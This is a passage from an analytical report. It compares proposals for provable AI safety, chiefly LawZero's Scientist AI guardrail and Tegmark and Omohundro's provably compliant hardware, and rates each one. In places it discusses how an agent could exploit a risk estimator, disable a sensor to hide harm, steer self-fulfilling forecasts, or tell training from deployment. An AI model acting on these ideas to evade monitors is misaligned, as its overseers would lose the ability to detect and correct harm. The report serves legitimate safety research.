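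The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory with a higher weight. With α at 0.05, the algae theory qualifies because its weight of 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, but the sediment theory doesn't because its weight of 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1.

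| α | Plausible theories | Cautious bound | Decision at a 2% limit | Guaranteed chance that the bound always holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Clean | 0.1% | Allow | at least 70% |
| 0.05 | Clean, algae | 5% | Block | at least 85% |
| 0.01 | All three | 60% | Block | at least 97% |

With α at 0.1, the "cautious" bound is lower than the average, so the method is only as cautious as the choice of α.

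### When the bound holds

If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory can't be lower than the true probability. The proof therefore only has to show that the true theory stays among the plausible ones.

Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior. They compare the inverse of that weight to the price of a share that never rises on average. If the price had a chance greater than δ of reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling at that point, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. So if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory's weight stays above α with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the weights of all theories sum to 1, the true theory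 then always qualifies.

This result covers data that change over time or depend on the agent's earlier actions. It has three conditions:

- The true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero. If the real danger is a cracked dam, three theories about water quality offer no protection.
- The system calculates the posterior weights exactly.
- α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, which nobody knows in practice.

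The last condition is easy to meet with three theories but very hard with a realistic number. Suppose each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its prior. A theory with a 1,000-digit description then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be even smaller. More data will eliminate many wrong theories, but it will not eliminate a theory that fits every observation so far and predicts disaster from the next action. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem.

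They also prove a simpler bound, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. In the example, this is again the sediment theory. This bound needs no α, but it requires independent observations from an unchanging source and theories that all make different predictions. It also holds only after some unspecified number of observations, N.

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds in a game with a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if it pays out too much. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no features determines the average payouts, so there are 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to update every weight exactly. In 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, a very small α made the guardrail reject almost every action, and an α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. Values in between performed much like the plain average, sometimes with fewer explosions and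 sometimes with more. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95 per cent assurance requires an α below 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10 per cent risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk carry a combined 93 per cent risk of an explosion.

### From exact weights to a trained predictor

A system that reasons about the open world can't list every theory, so LawZero plans to train a neural network to estimate the answers directly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that takes a question and estimates its posterior probability. A second component, the "Explainer", can suggest statements that bear on the question. The predictor estimates how likely those statements are to be true, and the system averages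 over the possibilities.

Software would rewrite sentences in the training data, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes "this author claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat". The predictor would then learn that somebody made the claim, treat its truth as unobserved, and assign it a probability. This is meant to let users ask what is true instead of what a person would say. So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what this software must do but have no finished algorithm.

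The guardrail has also changed since 2024. It now compares the odds of harm with and without the action, using the predictor's single estimate instead of the most alarming plausible theory. If the reservoir carries a 0.5 per cent risk while closed and 1.7 per cent once open, reopening it multiplies the odds of harm by about 3.4. A guardrail that blocks any doubling of the odds would stop this. Such a limit is stricter about rare harms than likely ones. It would allow an action that raises a risk from 50 to 60 per cent, because that multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

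The case for the predictor's accuracy is that it approaches the exact posterior as developers train it with more computation. This gives no error bound for a predictor that exists today. Suppose one method's error after t steps is 1/t and another's is 1/ln t. Both errors shrink to zero, but after a million steps the first is one in a million and the second is still about 7 per cent. A proof of convergence alone doesn't distinguish between these cases. The difference between convergence and a known error bound also separates levels 7 and 8 on the verifier scale in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". Bengio and colleagues leave the size of the error to future work.

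The approximation also has to stay reliable when the agent it guards against tries to exploit it. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked how developers could stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. Neural networks are prone to such loopholes, as the attacks on image classifiers show.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

The 2026 safety case tries to fill part of this gap. Instead of bounding the predictor's error, it bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior. They then prove:

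P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1 and therefore useless.

The proof takes a few lines because most of the result follows from the assumption that C is finite. Showing that the product is small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly. They expect R to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

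Independence is a very generous assumption. A predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one predictor in 100 has this flaw, the share is one in 100. The theorem does not require independence, and R could be much larger if harmful errors tend to occur together, as an appendix to the safety case notes, but without independence there is no estimate of R.

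Even if the product were small, other risks would remain. The safety case does not cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. It also assumes that a guardrail with the exact posterior would be safe over its whole period of use, which needs its own proof because small risks can accumulate. If 100 approved actions each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects add, the odds grow about 150-fold.

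### What counts as harm

The 2024 theorem treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leaves the definition open. Its authors hope that a system could learn what a written rule means and consider several interpretations at once. For example, "unsafe water" could mean water above a legal limit or water that makes somebody ill. If each interpretation belongs to a different theory, the cautious bound uses the more alarming one.

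Data can't always distinguish between theories of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change. If the agent disables the sensor, the records start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay plausible until the agent disables the sensor. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory classifies tampering as harm.

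In the 2026 design, people state the harmful event in ordinary language, for example that the AI system has made itself harder for people to inspect, retrain or shut down. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know which events to choose. They note that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they think an imperfect definition is good enough for a guardrail, because developers don't train the predictor to satisfy it.

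### Could a predictor acquire goals?

A system trained to predict might learn to influence what it predicts. Suppose it publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 10 per cent, depositors stay calm and the risk remains 10 per cent, but if it publishes 99 per cent, they withdraw their money and the risk rises to 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second makes the outcome more predictable. Developers who reward accuracy after the event would therefore train the system to publish the higher forecast, which makes the bank more likely to fail.

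LawZero proposes training a predictor only on a fixed set of past data and never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. If several forecasts would each prove accurate, separate code chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. This design removes the incentive in the bank example. It also rules out the common commercial practice of choosing between versions of a predictor by how well they performed with users.

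The formal version of the rule requires that certain swaps of equally likely futures leave training unchanged. Bengio and colleagues show its limits with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. A predictor that satisfies the condition can still steer the number towards zero, because zero stays the same when up and down are swapped. It can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because the swap would turn 5 into −5.

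Goals might also arise without being rewarded. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio argued that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors. This is the same argument as for a small R, and it has the same weakness. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* questions whether the approach avoids the problem at all, and predicts the same alignment failures as in AI agents.

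### Could anyone audit it?

Engineers could not inspect the predictor's world model as they would the audited models in ARIA's plan. LawZero partly addresses this with the Explainer, which puts the assumptions behind an answer into words. An auditor could read that the reservoir forecast assumes the sediment contains no mercury, and have it tested. The training objective also penalises explanations whose probabilities contradict each other.

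This makes individual answers easier to check, but the network may also rely on something it does not express in words. Bengio and colleagues concede they have not fully solved this problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. They argue that hidden reasoning would still need many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, so this defence also depends on a small C and R.

### LawZero's resources and results

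TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article, gives $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars. Early backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Gates Foundation later gave a grant. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia but did not state its value. Wikipedia puts the staff at about 30 in 2026. At $250,000 per person, the annual payroll would be $7.5 million, so the launch money alone could cover about four years of salaries but not much large-scale training.

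Bengio is co-president and scientific director, and Sam Ramadori is co-president and executive director. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) names the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the members of LawZero's board and advisory council.

LawZero's published work is mostly theoretical. Bengio and others set out the overall design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and the safety case followed in July 2026. One experimental paper on LawZero's publication list tests whether language models can detect dropout and noise, two kinds of random interference with their internal calculations. Developers often use dropout only in training, so a model that detects it might be able to tell training from real use. None of these publications reports results from a trained Scientist AI. The safety case proposes experiments, such as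 checking whether the predictor treats "X is true" differently from "someone said X".

At its launch, LawZero presented Scientist AI as a monitor for other companies' agents. By 2026 Bengio had extended the design and believed the predictor could itself become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The change answers the objection that customers want agents, but it moves the project towards the systems that its safety case excludes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as current research.

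Wiblin also reports the criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. The design makes this harder to avoid. According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that LawZero's job is to demonstrate the method so that others will pay for training at full scale. Under the safety case, only experimental versions can start from an existing language model, so a full version would have to be trained from scratch. Bengio replies that a large AI company could adopt the method because it only requires a different training objective and different data processing, but no company has announced that it will.

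### Ratings for the narrow and the full goal

The narrow goal rated here is to build a guardrail for AI agents in one domain, such as work on a company's computers, and to put a valid bound on the probability that an action it approves causes harm. The full goal is to provide the same guarantee for a general AI system in the open world.

| Predictor | Narrow goal | Full goal | What would change a rating |
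|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | Low: LawZero has not fixed a domain or the events that count as harm there | Low: "harm" has no agreed formal meaning | A list of measurable events, such as deleting files without permission, would raise the narrow goal to medium |
| Maturity of formal methods | Medium: the 2024 bound is proven for exact weights and works in a game with 1,024 theories | Low: nobody has proved such a bound for a learned predictor in the open world | A proven error bound for a trained predictor in real use would raise the narrow goal to high |
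| Feedback speed | Medium: developers could train a guardrail and test it against agents within months | Low: some harms would appear only after deployment | Tests that reveal wrong estimates within weeks would raise the narrow goal to high |
| Testable milestones | Low: the safety case proposes experiments but sets no targets or dates | Low: the same | Two dated targets with outside tests, the first within two years, would raise either goal to high |
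| Funding | Medium: donations can support the team for at least two years, but there is no published estimate of the cost | Medium: the same money supports work on this goal, but cannot pay for training at frontier scale | A funded plan with a credible estimate would raise either goal to high |
| Leadership | Medium: Bengio can redirect the research but has not delivered a comparable system | Medium: the same | A working guardrail with a valid bound would raise the full goal to high |

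LawZero could raise both low ratings for the narrow goal without new mathematics by choosing a domain, listing the harms to prevent in that domain, and setting dates for the experiments it has already proposed.

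## Provably compliant systems: Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

LawZero's guardrail would block an action if it estimated that harm was too likely. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) instead aims to make forbidden actions impossible. Machines that can do serious damage, such as DNA synthesisers, military drones and the chips that run AI, would contain secure hardware that stops them from acting without proof that the action follows agreed rules. Greater intelligence would not help an AI system get past this hardware, because no system can prove a false theorem or break the laws of physics.

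The proposal is strongest for rules that are easy to state and that a computer can enforce, but much weaker when the proof has to cover biology, human behaviour or an attacker with physical access to the machine.

### Code that carries a proof, and hardware that demands one

The basic component is proof-carrying code, an idea from a 1998 thesis by George Necula. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical actions with "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a specification before a device carries it out. Their examples include a plane that won't fly into buildings and an AI chip that runs only proof-carrying code. "Meta-contracts" would control how people may change the rules, for instance by a vote.

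The plan for AI itself has three steps. First, AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge. They then rewrite these as proof-carrying code. Finally, a global standard requires powerful hardware to reject any code without a valid proof. AI may write the code and the proof, but people keep control of the specification and the proof checker.

The deployed code would generally not be a neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider networks too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example of converting a network into verified code. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code. They then proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

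The algorithm is the addition method children learn at school, applied to binary numbers. At each position it adds two digits, a and b, to the carry c, then writes a digit s and passes a new carry c′ to the next position. The proof has to show that a + b + c = s + 2c′ at every position, since the new carry is worth twice as much as the digit just written. If the equation always holds, the algorithm gives the right sum for numbers of any length.

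Addition has a short algorithm and an exact specification, but nobody has written either for most of what a language model does. Tegmark responds that most of a large model's parameters store facts, so researchers could separate the much smaller part that contains algorithms and verify only that.

Compliant chips could also limit AI systems that nobody understands. A chip might stop working after a certain date or outside a permitted area. It might also need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down every system that depends on them by no longer issuing them.

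### A DNA synthesiser with a list of permitted sequences

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it with drones. They want to require proofs at every stage, including at the synthesiser that makes the DNA. The synthesiser's rule could take an easy form or a very hard one.

The easy form is a list of permitted sequences. Omohundro later explained that a biosafety board could decide which sequences are safe, and the machine would only have to enforce the board's decision. It could work as follows:

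1. The board approves a sequence and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
2. A laboratory sends the sequence and the signature to the synthesiser.
3. A secure chip in the synthesiser checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip orders the machine to make the sequence. If not, the machine does nothing.
5. If sensors detect tampering, the chip erases the keys that the machine needs to operate.

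Engineers can specify step 4 now as a rule that, for every sequence and signature, the program gives the order only if the signature is valid for that sequence. This rule relates inputs to outputs, so proving that the program follows it requires no biology. The claim that no unapproved DNA ever leaves the machine requires the further assumptions that nobody can forge a signature, steal the board's key, or bypass the chip, and that the chemistry produces what the chip ordered.

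A list of forbidden sequences would be as easy to specify but would protect people less. A sequence of 10,000 letters has 30,000 variants that differ from it in one letter and about 450 million that differ in two. A check for exact matches with the original would miss all of them, including any that are just as dangerous. A list of permitted sequences avoids this gap, but the board has to approve every new sequence that researchers want to make.

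The hard version of the rule is that the machine must not make any sequence harmful to humans. Somebody would first have to define harm, including harm to whom, at what dose and over what period. The proof would then need a model of how the products of any possible sequence behave in cells, in whole bodies and as they spread between people. It would also have to cover what people might do with the DNA after it leaves the machine.

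The 2023 paper mixes the two forms. It proposes that molecule-designing AI systems reject anything that is not "provably safe for humans", which is the hard form. In his later explanations, Omohundro defends only the list.

Even the list depends on tamper detection, which is itself a difficult problem. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that sensors measuring properties such as temperature, pressure, acceleration and electric fields will detect every physically possible attack. They present this as a challenge for future research because it requires formal models of both the hardware and the attacker. They also mention an attack in which a chip contains a hidden capacitor, which a rare instruction charges until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design would miss this because the capacitor isn't in the design. Erasing the keys also means that vandals could disable the machine by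 triggering the sensors.

### Does every true safety property have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable general AI, and they base part of the argument on Gödel's completeness theorem. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. Omohundro has also made the equivalent claim that any safety property a system has can be proved.

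In logic, a model of a set of axioms is any situation, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms are true. By the completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of the axioms can be proved from them. A statement that can't be proved is therefore false in at least one model, but that model need not be the real world.

Suppose engineers describe the synthesiser with two axioms:

- The machine makes a sequence only if the chip orders it.
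- The chip orders only approved sequences.

Together, these axioms imply that the machine makes only approved sequences. Without the first, there is no proof, because somebody could connect a laptop directly to the machine without violating the second. If the machine is in a case that nobody can open, it may still make only approved sequences. The proof is then missing because the axioms are incomplete, not because the machine can be attacked. It is more dangerous for the engineers to keep the first axiom when somebody can in fact bypass the chip, because they then have a valid proof of a false conclusion.

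The argument works better for a digital computer considered on its own. The computer has a finite number of states, so given a complete description of it, either some series of inputs leads to a forbidden state or there is a proof that none does. The proof might still be impractically long, since 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states. A good invariant makes it unnecessary to check them one by one. But a real computer also has physical properties that its digital description omits. For example, attackers have changed data in memory chips by repeatedly accessing nearby cells.

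Omohundro acknowledges that some axioms are unproven. Much of cryptography assumes that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and if that is false, many guarantees built on it fail. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who raises a similar doubt that a safety proof based on current physics might no longer be relevant after the next revision of the theory. Omohundro considers this a distant risk because current theory is extremely accurate at everyday energies. The more immediate problem is that the simplified models engineers use can have errors that matter.

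The theorem therefore shows only that if the designers' axioms do not imply that a system is safe, the designers have no guarantee of its safety. The system may still be safe. Omohundro's advice that engineers should design systems so that the proofs are possible, instead of trying to verify existing systems, still holds.

### A limit on safe, trusted and general systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends on strict definitions:

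- A **safe** system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A **trusted** system is one that people assume to be safe.
- A **general** system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system called A evaluates whether programs always stop. A program called G runs A on G's own code. G then runs forever if A outputs that G always stops, and stops immediately if A outputs anything else.

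If A is safe, it can't answer that G always stops, because that answer would be false. A must therefore give another answer, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. Because a human can solve a problem that A can't, A isn't general by this definition. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that behave randomly or sometimes fail to finish, and to tasks such as planning.

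This is much less damaging to provably compliant systems than it sounds. A synthesiser does not have to solve every problem a human can solve, and a very capable AI system could remain useful while declining to answer some questions. A second system that takes A's safety as an axiom could prove that G stops, although the same kind of puzzle would arise about that system. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may be enough for many practical purposes. They also define safety in terms of false claims rather than physical harm, which is harder to specify. RESI, a non-profit research institute, plans to work out which safety guarantees can be achieved under explicit assumptions.

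### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal methods give guarantees about symbols, and at best about rough approximations of physical systems. He pointed to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions.

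Omohundro replied that engineers already build bridges that last for centuries, using equations and safety rules known to be reliable within certain limits. AI could translate these rules into Lean and prove that each new design follows them, which would prevent many ordinary mistakes. But the rules were written for engineers who want the bridge to stand, and a hostile AI system could look for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, so his plan also requires better models than engineers have today.

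Biological systems are harder to model than bridges. Dickson noted that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had only meant a list of approved sequences. That answers the objection for the DNA synthesiser, but not for their paper's broader claim about AI systems that design molecules.

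Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, defended a more ambitious approach. She argued that researchers could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole body. They could check each of the virus's proteins against each surface protein on human cells, modelling only a tiny patch of membrane, to see whether the pair could let the virus in. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 surface proteins, researchers would need 30,000 checks. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of caution.

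This is a good example of how a crude model can support a strong guarantee. However, it covers only one way DNA can cause harm and would not, for instance, detect a sequence that encodes a toxin. It also requires models of protein interactions with known error bounds, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

Dickson's next objection was that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes.

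Omohundro countered that a proof doesn't always require a detailed prediction. For example, a weight of mass m moving without friction on a spring of stiffness k has energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed and x its distance from the resting point. This energy never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from that point. An engineer who knows only an upper limit on the energy can prove a limit on the movement that holds forever. Ammann similarly argued that a model can leave the exact temperature open and still support a proof that it stays below 50 degrees.

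These replies show that a guarantee can be possible even when data are missing. But the spring is an easy case because physicists know a quantity that limits its motion. Nobody has a comparable quantity for separating harmless DNA from harmful DNA, or safe advice from manipulation.

Hatfield-Dodds objected more generally that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because its developers still have to convince everyone that it matches reality. He would rather they studied the specific threats directly. Ammann replied that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that formal models at least make those assumptions explicit, though this helps only if somebody can test them.

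He also doubts that hand-written or extracted code can compete with neural networks at the tasks where machine learning is best. This is a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with verified code. Omohundro has since put more emphasis on gatekeepers that check each solution a network generates. This approach doesn't require extracting the network's algorithms, but somebody still has to specify what an acceptable solution is.

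Finally, Dickson asked how the owner of a synthesiser could know that it matches the one described in the proof. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, so he expects any guarantee to require continuous physical inspection. Omohundro proposes a verifiable record of how each component was made, moved and maintained. Such records would make fraud harder, but people would still have to trust the sensors and factories that produce them.

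### Verified software has come first

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro asked researchers to build a large collection of programs with specifications and proofs. FQxI's *Open-Source Tool Using AI to Check Code from Max Tegmark and colleagues* (2024) describes an early response called DafnyBench, the test of existing Dafny programs on which AI models improved so quickly. It has more than 750 programs and about 53,000 lines of code. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark put the success rate on DafnyBench at 96 per cent.

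Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is also helping to verify Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, says the joint effort, called Signal Shot, covers Signal's protocol and the code that implements it. Rolfe Schmidt represents Signal in the project and Tegmark represents the foundation. In slides from 2026, Tegmark presents VeriLib, a toolkit for planning such projects and showing how the parts of a program depend on each other. VeriLib also stores translations of Signal's code into formal languages, along with specifications and proofs.

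AI should speed up this kind of work. Lean FRO reports an experiment in which verifying a checker for the programming language Move took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. This suggests that the work went four or five times faster, though the comparison was not controlled.

Signal is a sensible target because cryptographers have precise definitions of secrecy and of what an attacker can do. Tegmark expects it to become the first formally verified messaging app. Success would give ordinary users verified code, but it would provide little evidence about compliant hardware. Even perfect messaging software can't protect a message on a phone that an attacker controls.

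The proposed hardware has commercial forerunners. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its chips that stores cryptographic keys, and a similar technology from Intel. They want to go further by formally modelling the hardware and the attacker's abilities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* lists hardware security as a possible application of its tools. Ammann has also pointed to Atlas Computing's research agenda, which includes ways to infer formal specifications from existing software.

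In the essay *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber recommend preparing for powerful future AI tools over building large systems with today's tools. They suggest that a control system that takes a software team a year to build might take an AI tool an afternoon two years later. The strategy makes sense for software, as the rapid progress in automated proof has shown. It is less convincing for tamper detection, because engineers still have to build devices, attack them and discover what their models left out.

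The full proposal also requires broad political agreement, which no research program controls. Tegmark wants governments to ban general AI systems that lack quantitative safety bounds, much as they ban the sale of untested drugs. Chip makers everywhere would then have to build the checks into their chips. Computers already in use would still lack them, and Omohundro has pointed out that a small open language model can run on a $90 computer.

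### Ratings for the narrow and the full goal

The narrow goal rated here is a DNA synthesiser that provably makes only sequences on an approved list, even when an attacker has physical access. The full goal is a general AI system that runs as proof-carrying code on compliant hardware and provably causes no serious harm in the open world. The funding rating for the narrow goal is the least certain, because a hardware company with no connection to Tegmark and Omohundro could pay for such a synthesiser.

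| Predictor | Narrow goal | Full goal | What would change a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | Medium: matching a list has an exact meaning, but the paper leaves open which physical attacks the proof must cover | Low: "harm" has no agreed formal meaning | An agreed list of attacks would raise the narrow goal to high |
| Maturity of formal methods | Low: verified software exists, but the paper treats provable tamper detection as a challenge for future research | Low: nobody has proved such a property for a realistic system | A tamper-detection proof for a simplified device would raise the narrow goal to medium |
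| Feedback speed | Medium: engineers could build a prototype and have experts attack it within months | Low: some harms would appear only after deployment | Attacks on a working prototype every few weeks would raise the narrow goal to high |
| Testable milestones | Low: the paper's hardware challenges have neither dates nor tests of success | Low: the same | Two dated prototypes with outside attacks, the first within two years, would raise the narrow goal to high |
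| Funding | Low: the paper attaches no budget or team to the device | Low: the paper asks whether survival is worth trillions of dollars but names no funder | A hardware team with at least two years of funding would raise the narrow goal to medium |
| Leadership | Medium: Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, can steer his foundation's research but has not delivered a comparable device | Low: nobody directs the governments and chip makers whose cooperation the plan needs | An international body with authority over AI chips and a named head would raise the full goal to medium |

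## The proposals compared, and what most threatens delivery

Two of the four live proposals have a narrow goal that looks achievable, and both goals concern verified software. None of the four has a credible route to the full goal, mainly because nobody knows how to write an adequate world model or safety specification for a general AI system, a problem that better proof tools would not solve.

### The ratings together

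All the ratings in the table are judgements. They apply to the precedents and ARIA's 2024 goal as they stood at the start, and to the other goals as of October 2026.

| Program and goal | Well-posedness | Maturity | Feedback | Milestones | Funding | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Precedents** | | | | | | |
| seL4 | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| HACMS | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
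| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Neural network proofs | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Narrow goals** | | | | | | |
| Autoformalization | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 goal | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 goal | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
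| Scientist AI | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Provably compliant systems | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Full goals** | | | | | | |
| Autoformalization | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Safeguarded AI | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Scientist AI | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Provably compliant systems | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

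Every full goal rates low on the first four predictors. Scientist AI rates higher than the others on funding and leadership because LawZero has a director and a paid team working towards the full goal. Otherwise, the leadership ratings hardly help to tell the projects apart. Every precedent and every narrow goal rates medium, because each project attempted something its leaders had never delivered before.

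### What separated the precedents

seL4 and HACMS largely met their aims. RSS gave Mobileye a sound driving rule, but not a car that provably never causes a crash. The tools for neural networks improved enormously, but they still can't handle many of the networks that engineers want to use.

No single predictor separates the two successes, seL4 and HACMS, from the other two precedents. All four had the same ratings for maturity and leadership. HACMS succeeded despite a low rating for feedback speed, while the neural network proofs rated high on it and did not succeed. In both successes, outsiders could tell whether the project had worked. Anyone could run seL4's proof through a checker, so it rated high on well-posedness. Each phase of HACMS ended with an outside attack, so it rated high on milestones. Neither RSS nor the neural network proofs rated high on either predictor.

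This pattern makes sense, but it is weak evidence. Two successes can be picked from four cases in six ways, and three of those would fit some rule of the form "high on this predictor or that one", so chance alone would produce such a pattern half the time.

UCLA's failed attempt to verify a Unix kernel in the 1970s had a goal about as well posed as seL4's, but its proof tools were far less mature. This pair is the closest thing to a controlled comparison among these projects, and it suggests that a clear goal isn't enough without suitable methods, though the two teams also differed in many other ways.

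There is also less evidence than the number of cases suggests. The four live proposals have no final results yet, and ARIA dropped its 2024 goal before anyone had attempted it. HACMS depended on seL4, so their successes are not independent. Projects that collapse early tend to leave few records, so they are easy to overlook as precedents.

### Does the order depend on the weights?

The predictors' weights are unknown, so total scores can't be used to determine which proposal is best, but they can show which comparisons depend on the weights. In the next table, low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2. "Technical" covers well-posedness, maturity and feedback, and "organisational" covers milestones, funding and leadership.

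| Program and goal | Equal weights | Technical predictors doubled | Organisational predictors doubled | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformalization, narrow | 8 | 13 | 11 | Medium |
| Safeguarded AI, 2026 | 8 | 11 | 13 | Medium |
| Scientist AI, narrow | 4 | 6 | 6 | Low |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Low |
| Provably compliant systems, narrow | 3 | 5 | 4 | Low |
| seL4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | Low |
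| HACMS | 6 | 8 | 10 | Low |
| Neural network proofs | 5 | 9 | 6 | Low |
| RSS | 4 | 6 | 6 | Low |

Autoformalization and ARIA's 2026 goal rate at least as high as Scientist AI and provably compliant systems on every predictor, and higher on several, so they stay ahead under any weighting of the predictors.

The order within each pair is less certain. Autoformalization leads ARIA's 2026 goal only if well-posedness and feedback together count for more than milestones and funding. Autoformalization is slightly favoured because there is better evidence that well-posedness matters than that funding does. However, ARIA has committed money and set a deadline, while no company has promised to deliver a verified kernel. Scientist AI leads provably compliant systems unless well-posedness counts for more than maturity and funding combined.

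If the goals are ranked by their weakest predictor, the same two come out on top because only they have no low rating. Autoformalization's place depends on a single judgement, the rating of its milestones, which a stricter reader could make low because its benchmarks provide tests but no target dates.

The weakest-predictor rule is also too harsh. All four precedents had at least one low rating, so the rule would have predicted failure for seL4 and HACMS. A milder version counts only low ratings on well-posedness and maturity. It would have flagged the UCLA project but none of the four precedents. It flags every full goal and two of the current narrow goals. Those two are Scientist AI, because the harms it should prevent are undefined, and provably compliant systems, because they depend on tamper detection that nobody has proved.

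### The threats in order

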